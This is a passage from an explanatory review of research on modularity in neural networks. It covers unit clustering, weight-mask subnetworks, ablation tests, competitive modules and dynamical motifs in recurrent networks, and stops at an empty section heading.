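Hod and colleagues found more unusually important clusters than expected by chance in every network they tested for importance, but the typical cluster was often unremarkable. They compared a cluster's value x with the random groups' average μ using 2x/(x + μ), which is 1 when the two are equal and can approach 2. For importance, the average was between 1.06 and 1.21 in VGG-16, a large ImageNet network, depending on the clustering method. It was between 0.93 and 0.98 in ResNet-18, another large ImageNet network, where most clusters mattered no more than random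 groups.

To measure coherence, the researchers generated an image that excited a whole cluster as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the neurons detect related things. Clusters based on activity scored highest, averaging up to 1.38, but this is partly a result of the method, since neurons with correlated activity should be easier to excite together. Clusters based only on weights don't have this problem, and they still averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 in the two largest networks tested this way.

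Clusters were not specialised by class. Hod and colleagues removed each one and measured how much the damage varied between classes, such as different digits or types of object. In every network, the damage varied less on average than it did for random groups. The clusters may correspond to features that many classes share, but these tests don't identify the features. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups worth studying, not for determining what a group does. The method also can't detect reuse, because in the network with two multipliers, both could be important and coherent.

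### What drives a unit and what it affects

Two units can respond to the same inputs but have different effects. Suppose two units in a digit classifier both respond to a closed loop, but one raises the score for 6 and the other raises the score for 9. A method based on activity would group them because their activity is correlated, while a method based on their effects would separate them.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much this matters in more than 300 digit classifiers. They defined four kinds of similarity between units. Two are "upstream", meaning that they depend on what drives the units:

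- how strongly the units' activity varies together across images
- how similarly the units respond to small changes in the pixels

The other two are "downstream" and depend on what the units affect:

- how similarly the units influence the network's final layer
- how much one unit's effect on the loss depends on the activity of the other

Each measure also had a normalised version, making eight in total. For each of the eight, the researchers calculated the similarity of every pair of units in a layer and searched for the division with the highest Q. They then compared the divisions on a scale from 0, when the groupings are unrelated, to 1, when one grouping predicts the other.

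The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The same split appeared in wider and deeper networks. Two different divisions can sometimes score almost equally well on the same data, so Lange and colleagues also calculated the Q of each measure's best division under the other measures, and this confirmed the split.

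Training made the two families agree only slightly more. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it is not evidence that training created modules. The researchers acknowledge that reading digits may have no meaningful modular solution, and that the two families might agree better on tasks with clearer parts. Until someone shows that they do, anyone who claims that a cluster has one function needs to specify whether "function" means what the units respond to or what they do.

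The same experiments suggest why dropout makes networks more clusterable. In the main experiment, dropout raised Q more than any other method Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed. Units within a cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another when dropout turned it off. Lange and colleagues think this may also explain the effect of dropout on weights that Filan and colleagues found. If so, some of the highest clusterability scores reflect redundant units rather than a better division of functions between clusters.

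### Training networks to be clusterable

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, a network can be trained to form stronger ones. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) did this using a score, C, which is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. For k equal clusters, C is about 1/k by chance and 1 when no connections link different clusters. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5.

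Unlike many measures of modularity, C can be part of the loss function, because gradient descent can increase it directly. The researchers divided layers into four equal blocks before training and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. Starting from blocks chosen by a clustering algorithm gave no lasting advantage. A small network built like a language model learned to do modular addition (which wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly, while every component became fully clusterable.

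Separating the weights into blocks did not give the blocks separate functions. To test for specialisation, Golechha and colleagues switched off all blocks but one to see whether it was sufficient for recognising a class, or switched off only that block to see whether it was necessary. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one block was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but blocks in an ordinary network also specialised in classes. In Gemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward, and the reward made performance worse.

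In GPT-2, the clustered blocks were less self-contained than arbitrary blocks of a model fine-tuned without the reward. With only one block running in a middle layer, the clustered model got about 80% of its predictions wrong, considerably more than the model trained without the reward. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that sparse connections between groups do not guarantee separate functions.

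Clustering did have the benefit of producing smaller circuits, which should be easier to study even if the blocks have no clear function. Golechha and colleagues isolated a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by removing connections that contributed little to recognising that class. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. Connections between blocks made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so their removal cannot explain the difference.

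### Modules that compete for inputs

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* compares this kind of clustering with the competitive method described earlier, in which only the module that responds most strongly to an image runs. The main comparison divides one layer of an image classifier into four modules. The measure of specialisation is again the mutual information between an image's class and its most responsive module, with a maximum of about 1.39 here.

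| Data and method | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-100, clustered | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100, competitive | 57.8% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100, clustered | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, competitive | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Clustering the weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-100, and it barely increased specialisation on either. Competition had a similar effect on accuracy and produced modules that were much more closely related to class. The groupings it produced were also partly reproducible. When the researchers trained separate networks with four and eight modules, 28% of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% for random assignments. Clustered networks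 did no better than chance on this test.

The ablation results are less clear. The researchers matched each class with the module that responded to it most often, removed that module, and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on all others. In the layer used for the table, the difference was 11.0 percentage points for competitive modules, 21.9 for clustered ones and 10.6 for arbitrary quarters of an ordinary layer. In the next layer, the differences were 18.2, 13.9 and 6.8. These figures come from one training run per method, and the clustered modules were very uneven, with one matched to 86 of the 100 classes in the later layer. Still, in the first of these layers, the competitive and ordinary networks differed greatly in mutual information but hardly at all in this difference in accuracy loss. Even arbitrary blocks should show some effect, because the test matches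 each class with the block that responds to it most.

Modules that look specialised can also fail when used alone, as the control with all modules active during training showed. This happens because the rest of the network learns to use the modules' combined output, so each module needs to supply only part of the answer. The extra loss terms can still make different modules respond most strongly to different classes, but switching off the others at test time removes contributions the network relies on. When only the chosen module runs during training, the classification error updates only that module within its layer, and it has to learn to work without the others.

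A network with two competitive layers reached 59.4% accuracy with one module active in each layer, but only 36.2% with all the modules active.

Even the competitive modules are self-contained only within their layer. Each depends on shared earlier layers to process the image and on a shared classifier to turn its output into an answer. Dividing the network by class may also reduce reuse, since modules for dogs and vehicles could each have to learn an operation that both need. When the researchers applied competition to an earlier layer, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.2%, which they attribute to losing computation that classes had shared.

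## Searching for modules with weight masks

Clustering methods start with a group of units and then test what the group does. Csordás and colleagues instead start with a function and search for the weights that perform it. Each candidate module therefore comes with a proposed function, which most of the clusters in image classifiers lacked, but researchers can find modules only for functions they think to name.

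### How mask training works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network on the whole task until it is nearly perfect, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, such as the addition problems in a mixture of addition and multiplication, and use only those examples from here on.
3. Give each weight an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight: pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). Every probability starts at 0.9.
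4. Repeatedly draw a random mask from these probabilities, set the dropped weights to zero, run the subtask and adjust the lᵢ by gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is the error on the subtask plus a penalty, α × Σ lᵢ, so a weight's probability falls unless dropping the weight would raise the error.
5. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and drop the rest.

The choice to keep or drop a weight has no gradient, so the method treats the choice as smooth when it calculates adjustments to the mask. The mask must still contain only zeros and ones, because fractional values could rescale the weights and might then change what the network computes.

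If α is too small, masks keep weights they don't need, which makes two subtasks appear to share more weights than they do, and if it is too large, masks drop essential weights. Csordás and colleagues choose α by training a mask on the whole task. They raise α until accuracy begins to fall, then lower it until the masked network recovers, for example to more than 95% of its original accuracy.

If the network specialises, the subnetwork for addition should add correctly but fail at multiplication, and its complement, the weights that the mask drops, should do the reverse. The second requirement is hard to meet because removing the addition subnetwork also removes any weights that both operations need. Losing even a few of these may make multiplication fail, even if most of the weights it uses are not shared.

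### Measuring overlap

Two scores describe how far a pair of masks, A and B, coincide. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in either. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides it by the size of the smaller mask:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Suppose the addition mask keeps 100 weights, the multiplication mask keeps 380, and 60 weights are in both. The union contains 100 + 380 − 60 = 420 weights, so IoU is 60/420 ≈ 0.14, while IoMin is 60/100 = 0.60. Multiplication uses most of the addition weights, but IoU is low because the masks differ so much in size. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, IoU would be only 0.26. The size ratio comes from the experiments, in which multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

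Neither score subtracts the overlap expected by chance. In a layer of 1,000 weights, random masks of these sizes would share 38 weights on average, giving an IoMin of 0.38. In a layer of 100,000 weights, they would share almost none. Csordás and colleagues avoid relying on overlap where they can, because it is unclear how much sharing a good solution should have. Their main evidence is the change in accuracy when they remove weights.

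### Two operations, and one operation twice

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained feedforward networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform.

One experiment tested reuse by training networks to compute both a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own input and output units, but the operation and the range of numbers were the same, so a single adder could have handled both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time because it cannot use the same weights to compute two different sums at once.

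In both experiments, each subnetwork running alone performed its own function almost perfectly and got the other function right at most 3% of the time. The table gives average accuracy after the researchers removed a subnetwork and ran the rest of the network.

| Network | Function removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
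| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

The two additions were more independent of each other than addition was of multiplication, which is the opposite of what would happen if the network divided its weights by operation. The overlap scores were consistent with this. Addition and multiplication shared weights mainly in the input and output layers, which both have to use, while the two additions shared few weights in any layer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where data enter and leave the network than on whether the operation is the same. The networks had learned addition twice, like the network with two multipliers in the earlier example.

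Some of this independence is trivial, since the two sums cannot share weights in the first or last layer. A stricter test removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, and used a mask trained on the whole task for the input and output layers. The sums were still separable, but less cleanly in the feedforward network, which scored 7% or 8% on the targeted sum and just over 60% on the other. The LSTM scored 16% on the targeted sum and at least 97% on the other.

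Another variation is harder to reconcile with two separate adders. When the researchers removed only the hidden weights chosen for one sum and left the input and output layers whole, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. The remaining hidden weights could evidently still compute the sum, so a mask finds one sufficient set of weights rather than the only one. Those remaining weights include the ones chosen for the other sum, so one pair of numbers might be able to use the other pair's adder. Csordás and colleagues found no explanation for this result.

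The researchers also looked for reuse across a sequence of tasks. Each task used the same images of handwritten digits but shuffled the pixels in a different fixed way. A network can solve a new task by relearning only its first layer, which undoes the shuffle. The researchers trained weights and masks together, froze the weights that each task used, and reset the first layer for each new task so that it could adapt. They expected the tasks to share the later layers completely, but sharing stayed below 20% while the network still had free weights and rose only as the layers filled up. The later layers shared much more when old weights started with a high probability of being kept (0.88) and new ones with a low probability (0.27), so a shared solution was available that ordinary training did not favour.

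### Why a network might learn the same thing twice

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. A shared multiplier may have to take numbers from an adder in one expression and directly from the input in another, and the numbers must arrive in the same encoding in both cases. In an ordinary network, the weights that move a number also transform it, so preserving its encoding requires a special arrangement of weights, and learning a second multiplier may be easier.

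One of their checks shows that a shared solution to the double-addition task exists. They took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received no information about which sum was being computed. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, which also shows that the method can detect sharing. But the check does not show that routing is the reason training fails to find the shared solution.

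Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, move information around with attention, but this can solve only part of the problem. They can apply the same weights to several positions at once, so one multiplier could compute both products in a × b + c × d. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

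Spare capacity probably contributes too. For addition and multiplication, the feedforward network had five layers of 2,000 units, although a network with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units can solve the task. Csordás and colleagues chose large networks because networks too small for their task tend to share more weights. Their results therefore describe networks with ample capacity to learn an operation twice, and are weaker evidence about networks with little spare capacity.

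### Commands, school mathematics and photographs

SCAN is a set of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. Researchers usually use it to test how networks behave on new combinations, but Csordás and colleagues used it to study weights. They trained an LSTM and a Transformer on every kind of command, so both could handle all the combinations. They then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. If the network applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the mask should keep that rule, because the restricted set still used "twice" with other verbs.

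The subnetworks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks recognise patterns instead of applying reusable rules. Alternatively, a network could have one rule for "twice" but separate connections from each verb to that rule. A mask trained without the combined "jump" commands would then drop the connections for "jump" even though the rule was shared. The subnetworks also did considerably better than networks trained only on the restricted commands, so the masks had kept something that transferred.

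Experiments on school mathematics had a similar result. A separate transformer learned each of five kinds of problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. Masks trained on easy problems performed consistently worse on hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets contain some easy problems, so a subnetwork that solved only easy problems would still score above zero.

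For photographs, the researchers trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and further masks that each left out one class. They kept the output layer fixed so that the network could still predict the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network, and by almost 100% for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on other classes fell little. When "airplane" was left out, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

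This looks like strong specialisation by class, but the test may exaggerate it. When "airplane" is never the right answer, mask training rewards removing any weight that makes "airplane" more likely. Part of the loss may come from this suppression rather than from the absence of weights used only for aeroplanes. Dropout also mattered, as it did for clustering. In the small network, the losses per class were roughly 30% to 40% greater with dropout.

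### Two subroutines in one network

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to study a different question, whether a network that learns a two-part rule handles each part in its own subnetwork. They call this structural compositionality, and their answer was more positive.

Each problem presents four images, three of which follow a rule. In one task, the rule is that one shape must be inside another and also touch it. The network turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the image whose list is least similar to the others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two other tasks combine "inside" or "contact" with the number of shapes. The language tasks use four sentences instead of images. In some, one subroutine checks whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other checks the same for the verb. In others, the two subroutines do this for a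 pronoun and the noun it refers to.

To find the subnetwork for "inside", the researchers trained a mask on problems in which only that property identifies the odd image. Then they ran two tests, using one set of problems that depends on "inside" and another that depends on "contact".

- In the subnetwork test, the "inside" subnetwork runs alone and should do better on the "inside" problems.
- In the ablation test, the rest of the network runs without the subnetwork and should do better on the "contact" problems.

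If the network had learned only the combined rule, without separating its parts, there should be no difference on either test.

The researchers used two image networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, and BERT-Small, a language model with four layers. Nearly all the trained networks solved their tasks more than 99% of the time, and the researchers excluded one that did not. They usually trained three copies per task and three masks per subroutine.

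The subnetwork test was significant for all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine. The ablation test was significant for only eight: three of six in ResNet50, two of six in Wide ResNet50 and three of four in BERT-Small. The clearest image results came from ResNet50 on the task that combines "inside" with number, where both subroutines could be removed separately. When the task combined number with contact, "contact" had its own subnetwork, but counting seemed to be spread more widely.

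In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number", three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three masks for "number" agreed much less, with IoUs between 0.13 and 0.52. The overlap between the two subroutines was mostly 0.03 to 0.12, rising to 0.32 in the final layer. In every layer, this overlap was lower than the agreement among the masks for either subroutine. However, it was calculated using only the weights that all three masks for a subroutine shared, which lowers the overlap when the masks disagree.

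These are the best separations the researchers could obtain, not typical ones. For each trained network and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one with the largest ablation effect on a separate set of problems, provided that the subnetwork performed its own subroutine well. The subroutines may also be simpler than their names suggest. In the language tasks, the subject is always the second word, so a network can check that position without analysing the sentence.

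BERT-Small models pretrained on general text produced separable subnetworks more reliably than models trained from scratch, although two of three pretrained copies failed to learn one of the pronoun tasks. Pretraining gave ResNet50 no clear benefit, but it was pretrained only on images from the tasks themselves, which gave it much less to learn from. The different results may therefore not reflect a difference between language and vision.

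### Separable parts without reuse

One study concludes that networks fail to reuse modules, and the other that they often break a task into modular parts. These findings are compatible because a network can have separable parts without reusing any of them. The double-addition experiment tests whether identical operations share weights, while *Break It Down* tests whether different operations have separable weights.

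Lepori and colleagues also note that, on SCAN, Csordás and colleagues masked subsets of the commands but never searched for a subnetwork that performs one operation, such as repeating an action. The odd-one-out tasks reveal little about reuse. The same network processes all four images, so reuse across images is guaranteed by design, and within each image every subroutine is needed only once.

The two studies are most comparable on addition and multiplication, where Csordás and colleagues also tried to separate different operations. In the feedforward network, removing the weights for addition left most of the multiplication intact, but removing those for multiplication ruined both operations. Lepori and colleagues likewise found that some subroutines could be separated cleanly and others could not. Both studies suggest that networks often separate different functions, though unreliably.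 Neither shows composition, because finding two separable parts does not show that the network combines their outputs.

### Finding a function or creating one

Masking alone can make an untrained network perform a task. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks on networks while keeping their random weights fixed. The masked networks correctly classified 95.3% of handwritten digits and 65.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs, where chance is 10%. When the researchers also scaled up the remaining weights in each layer to compensate for the missing ones, the best results rose to 97.8% and 76.3%. Networks of the same design with trained weights reached 97.7% and 78.3%.

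This also works on harder problems. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights and found a subnetwork, containing 30% of those weights, that classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A trained ResNet-34 of about the same size as the subnetwork was equally accurate, and the trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%.

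The explanation is the number of possible masks, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep half of only 100 weights. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. Choosing which weights to keep is therefore a form of training. If a masked network can add, the kept weights may be the ones the full network uses for addition, or they may normally do something else and add only when the other weights are removed.

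The danger depends on how many weights the mask keeps. Ramanujan and colleagues got the best results when masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and accuracy fell when they kept very few. The ResNet50 masks in *Break It Down* kept between 0.4% and 42% of the weights available to them. A mask at the lower end leaves less freedom to build something new, though still a great deal in a network with millions of weights.

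Csordás and colleagues checked for this problem by masking only half of a network's layers. If a mask had created a new function, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. It fell more in a large feedforward network for double addition when the early layers were masked, but not in a smaller version of the same network. The masks were also stable, with an average IoU of 93% between two masks trained for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In the main experiments, each mask was trained on problems the network had already learned, so the easiest way to do well was probably to keep the weights that already solved them.

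Ablation answers this more directly. If a mask builds a function that the intact network does not use, there is no particular reason to expect that removing those weights will harm that function more than others. Lepori and colleagues ran both of their tests on randomly initialised networks and found that the subnetwork test was weak evidence. On that test, trained ResNet50 networks did not differ significantly from random ones for any of the six subroutines. Trained BERT-Small networks differed significantly from random ones for three of four subroutines.

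The ablation results were more informative. After ablation, random ResNet50 networks fell to chance on both kinds of problem, and random BERT-Small networks often showed the opposite of the predicted pattern. Trained networks differed significantly from random ones for all four BERT-Small subroutines and three of the six in ResNet50. The other three ResNet50 subroutines, which had all passed the subnetwork test, were the two from the inside-and-contact task and number when combined with contact.

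Even this control is limited, because a random ResNet50 that performs at chance on both problems will show no difference between them, so a trained network needs to show little more than some difference to beat it. The same three subroutines had already failed the ordinary ablation test. The random networks also used mask settings chosen to suit the trained networks, which gave the trained networks an advantage.

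A better control for ablation is to remove other weights from the same trained network. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) does this for a subnetwork that predicts the next token from the current one alone. Removing that subnetwork from two language models, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 large, badly damaged the text they produced. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size, with the same distribution across the model, had little or no visible effect. Another way to reduce the risk that a mask search assembles a new function is to score each weight separately, without searching over combinations. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* silences one weight at a time and keeps those that matter for each rule.

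### Masks in more recent studies

Later researchers have mostly extended the method instead of repeating the original experiments. For example, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) trains masks on language models using the version of the method from *Break It Down*, in which the mask's continuous values gradually become zeros and ones, without random sampling.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) searched for a subnetwork that generalises better than the full network. They trained small Transformers to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

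The whole network translated 99.9% of familiar sentence types correctly, 47.0% of those with the new indirect objects and none of those with the new subjects. Masks raised accuracy to 91.4% on the new indirect objects and 57.0% on the new subjects. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the network already had a better solution. However, they trained each mask on examples of the new structure and tested it on other examples of the same structure. The mask may therefore have learned part of the solution itself, especially for the new subjects, where accuracy rose from 0%. Csordás and colleagues generally avoided this problem by choosing subtasks from the original training data.

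The subnetwork was not fully compositional either. Its accuracy fell when Kumon and Yanaka erased information about grammatical structure from its activity, but they also found signs that it used a method that did not depend on this information. A subnetwork can therefore be accurate on new combinations while only partly working by combining grammatical parts.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) is the closest recent test of reuse. It examines whether a language model retrieves a fact from the same place when asked for it in different formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and filling in a blank. The researchers trained a mask over neurons and attention heads, rather than individual weights, for every combination of fact and format. They did this in four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

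In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, removing the components selected for a country's official language in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, relative to the original level. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. The researchers prevented the masks for a fact from overlapping, but the masks barely overlapped even without this restriction.

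These results resemble double addition on a much larger scale, but they do not rule out a shared store of facts. Mask training penalised any effect on other formats, so it favoured components that the formats do not share. A model could keep each fact in one place and use separate components to turn it into a multiple-choice answer or a full sentence. Removing the components for one format would then harm performance in that format without affecting the others.

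Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the components carry the fact. They replaced the country's name with meaningless text, then restored the activity the components had shown on the original question. This recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy, but the restored activity could include information from a shared store earlier in the model.

Their evidence from training is harder to explain that way. They tracked facts through 105 saved versions of a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. If all formats read from one store, a model that has learned a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it has learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the model did not retrieve the fact in the other format by the expected point. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%, or 33.5% under a stricter definition of having learned a fact.

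## Whether modules lie in neurons or in directions of activity

Clustering assigns whole units to modules, and Elhelo and colleagues masked whole neurons and attention heads. Methods like these can miss a module that lies in a direction of activity, which is a pattern across many units, when each unit takes part in several functions.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and must output both. Its two hidden units carry

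h₁ = (x + y)/√2 and h₂ = (x − y)/√2

and the output layer recovers x as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If x = 3 and y = 1, zeroing h₁ changes the outputs to 1 and −1, so both are wrong by 2. Zeroing h₂ changes them to 2 and 2, so both are wrong by 1. The two errors are equal for any x and y, so ablating units can never produce a double dissociation.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals x, and (h₂ − h₁)/√2, which equals −y. Zeroing the first coordinate and rotating back gives outputs of 0 and 1, which removes x and spares y. Zeroing the second gives 3 and 0. The network is the same as before, and only the coordinates used to describe its activity have changed. (A weight mask could also separate the two functions here, because x and y have their own input and output weights.)

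Rotation doesn't always separate x from y. If the hidden units hold x + 0.6y and 0.8y, zeroing the first removes x and leaves y intact, but zeroing the second changes the output for x to x + 0.6y. No rotation can separate the two, because x and y move the activity in directions that are not perpendicular. That takes a linear map that can also stretch and skew the axes.

### Clusters and shared motifs

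The question of whether modules lie in units or in directions arose in studies of recurrent networks trained on many small tasks, mostly ones that neuroscientists use with animals. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained single networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. A "rule input" specified which task to perform. For each unit, they calculated task variance, or how much its activity varied across the stimuli in a task. The units formed clusters that were active in the same groups of tasks. Silencing the cluster for opposite responses, for example, mainly impaired the tasks that required those responses.

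Clustering depended mostly on the activation function, the non-linear function each unit applies. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative and have no upper limit, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, formed only two, the fewest the algorithm allowed.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used 15 similar tasks to investigate what the clusters compute. They looked for fixed points, which are states where the activity would stay if the input did not change. In tasks that require remembering a direction, the fixed points form a ring, and the network's position on the ring stores the direction after the stimulus has gone. The researchers call a structure like this, together with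 the dynamics around it, a dynamical motif.

One way to test whether two tasks share a motif is to gradually change the rule input from one task's to the other's and track the network's fixed points. When both tasks required remembering a direction, the ring of fixed points moved smoothly without breaking up, which suggests that both tasks used the same ring. When one task required a delayed response away from the stimulus and the other an immediate response toward it, the relevant fixed point jumped. A jump is weaker evidence against a shared motif than a smooth transition is for one, because a different path between the two inputs might have avoided the jump.

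Tasks that share a motif use the same region of activity, in which the network's weights produce the same behaviour. The current input and the activity left over from the previous stage determine whether the network enters that region. Shared weights alone are not evidence of reuse, because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of every task. The module is therefore not a separate set of weights, and it need not be a separate set of units.

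Motifs can also be combined in sequence. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, one with a delayed opposite response and one with a remembered response in the same direction. To teach the networks a third task, a remembered opposite response, they froze all the existing weights and trained only a new rule input of 256 numbers. The networks learned this task about as quickly as networks that had first learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned an opposite response were slower and less reliable. The method worked less well for tasks that required deciding whether two stimuli matched, which had unusual motifs.

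Much larger networks without noise still shared motifs, so spare capacity did not prevent sharing. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues found that networks in the double-addition experiment learned addition twice. A likely reason is that the two sums had separate input and output units, while these tasks mostly use the same units.

Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, also found the shared motifs by calculating how a small disturbance at one moment affects a network's later activity and comparing these effects between tasks. In 92% of comparisons, a pair of task periods that shared a known motif scored as more similar than a pair that did not. The figure was 94% for a measure based on task variance and 85% for one based on how units' activity varies together. But Hazelden's measure still reached 81% after the motif labels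 were shuffled among periods of the same type, so much of its success comes from distinguishing stimulus, memory and response periods.

### Why the activation function matters

Driscoll and colleagues found similar groups of task periods in tanh networks, but the groups were not aligned with individual units. They suggest that networks keep motifs in perpendicular directions to stop them interfering. If activity cannot be negative and training penalises high activity, the perpendicular directions with the lowest penalty are the units themselves. An experiment in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) supports this. Networks that had to report an object's identity and location used separate neurons for the two when activity was non-negative and training penalised large weights and activity. Without these constraints, individual neurons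 responded to both.

Non-negative activity probably doesn't fully explain the clustering. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of tanh that is never negative, and it produced as few clusters as ordinary tanh. Both versions flatten at high inputs, unlike softplus and ReLU. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) predicts that this flattening should suppress modularity in networks trained with a certain kind of noise, though its argument for non-linear networks is only approximate.

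### Three kinds of map

Saha and colleagues turned the distinction between units and directions into a test. They apply a matrix Q to a network's activity h and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first two blocks are candidate modules for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. Q can be one of three kinds of matrix:

- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each module is a set of units.
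- An *orthogonal* map can also rotate the activity, which is enough for the first example above.
- An *invertible* map can also stretch and skew it, as the second example requires. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, rules out extreme distortions.

Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal map is invertible, so the strictest kind that works shows how the network arranges the two functions.

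For recurrent networks, the researchers train Q together with two linear readouts, one that must solve task A from z_A alone and one that must solve task B from z_B alone. Gradient descent cannot adjust a permutation directly, so they train a matrix of positive numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then replace it with the nearest permutation. They build the orthogonal maps from a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. They start training an invertible map from the best orthogonal one and penalise a high condition number.

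This objective does not directly reward a double dissociation, since z_A could also contain everything task B needs. However, the researchers checked the map every 100 steps and kept the version whose ablations did the most selective damage, so this selection favoured dissociation. They then tested that version on new trials. At every time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero, applied the inverse of Q and let the network continue.

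The double dissociation index (DDI) summarises the results:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

Δˢᵉˡ is the loss of accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral loss on the other task. The index is the smaller targeted loss minus the larger collateral loss. In one experiment, networks saw moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour. They were right about 87% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on motion and 4 on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The index is about 0.28 when calculated from the unrounded losses (the rounded ones give 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27). A perfect score would be 1, but a network reduced to guessing between two answers would still be right half the time and so lose only 37 points, which means the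 dissociation is stronger than a score of 0.28 suggests.

### Dissociations that units do not show

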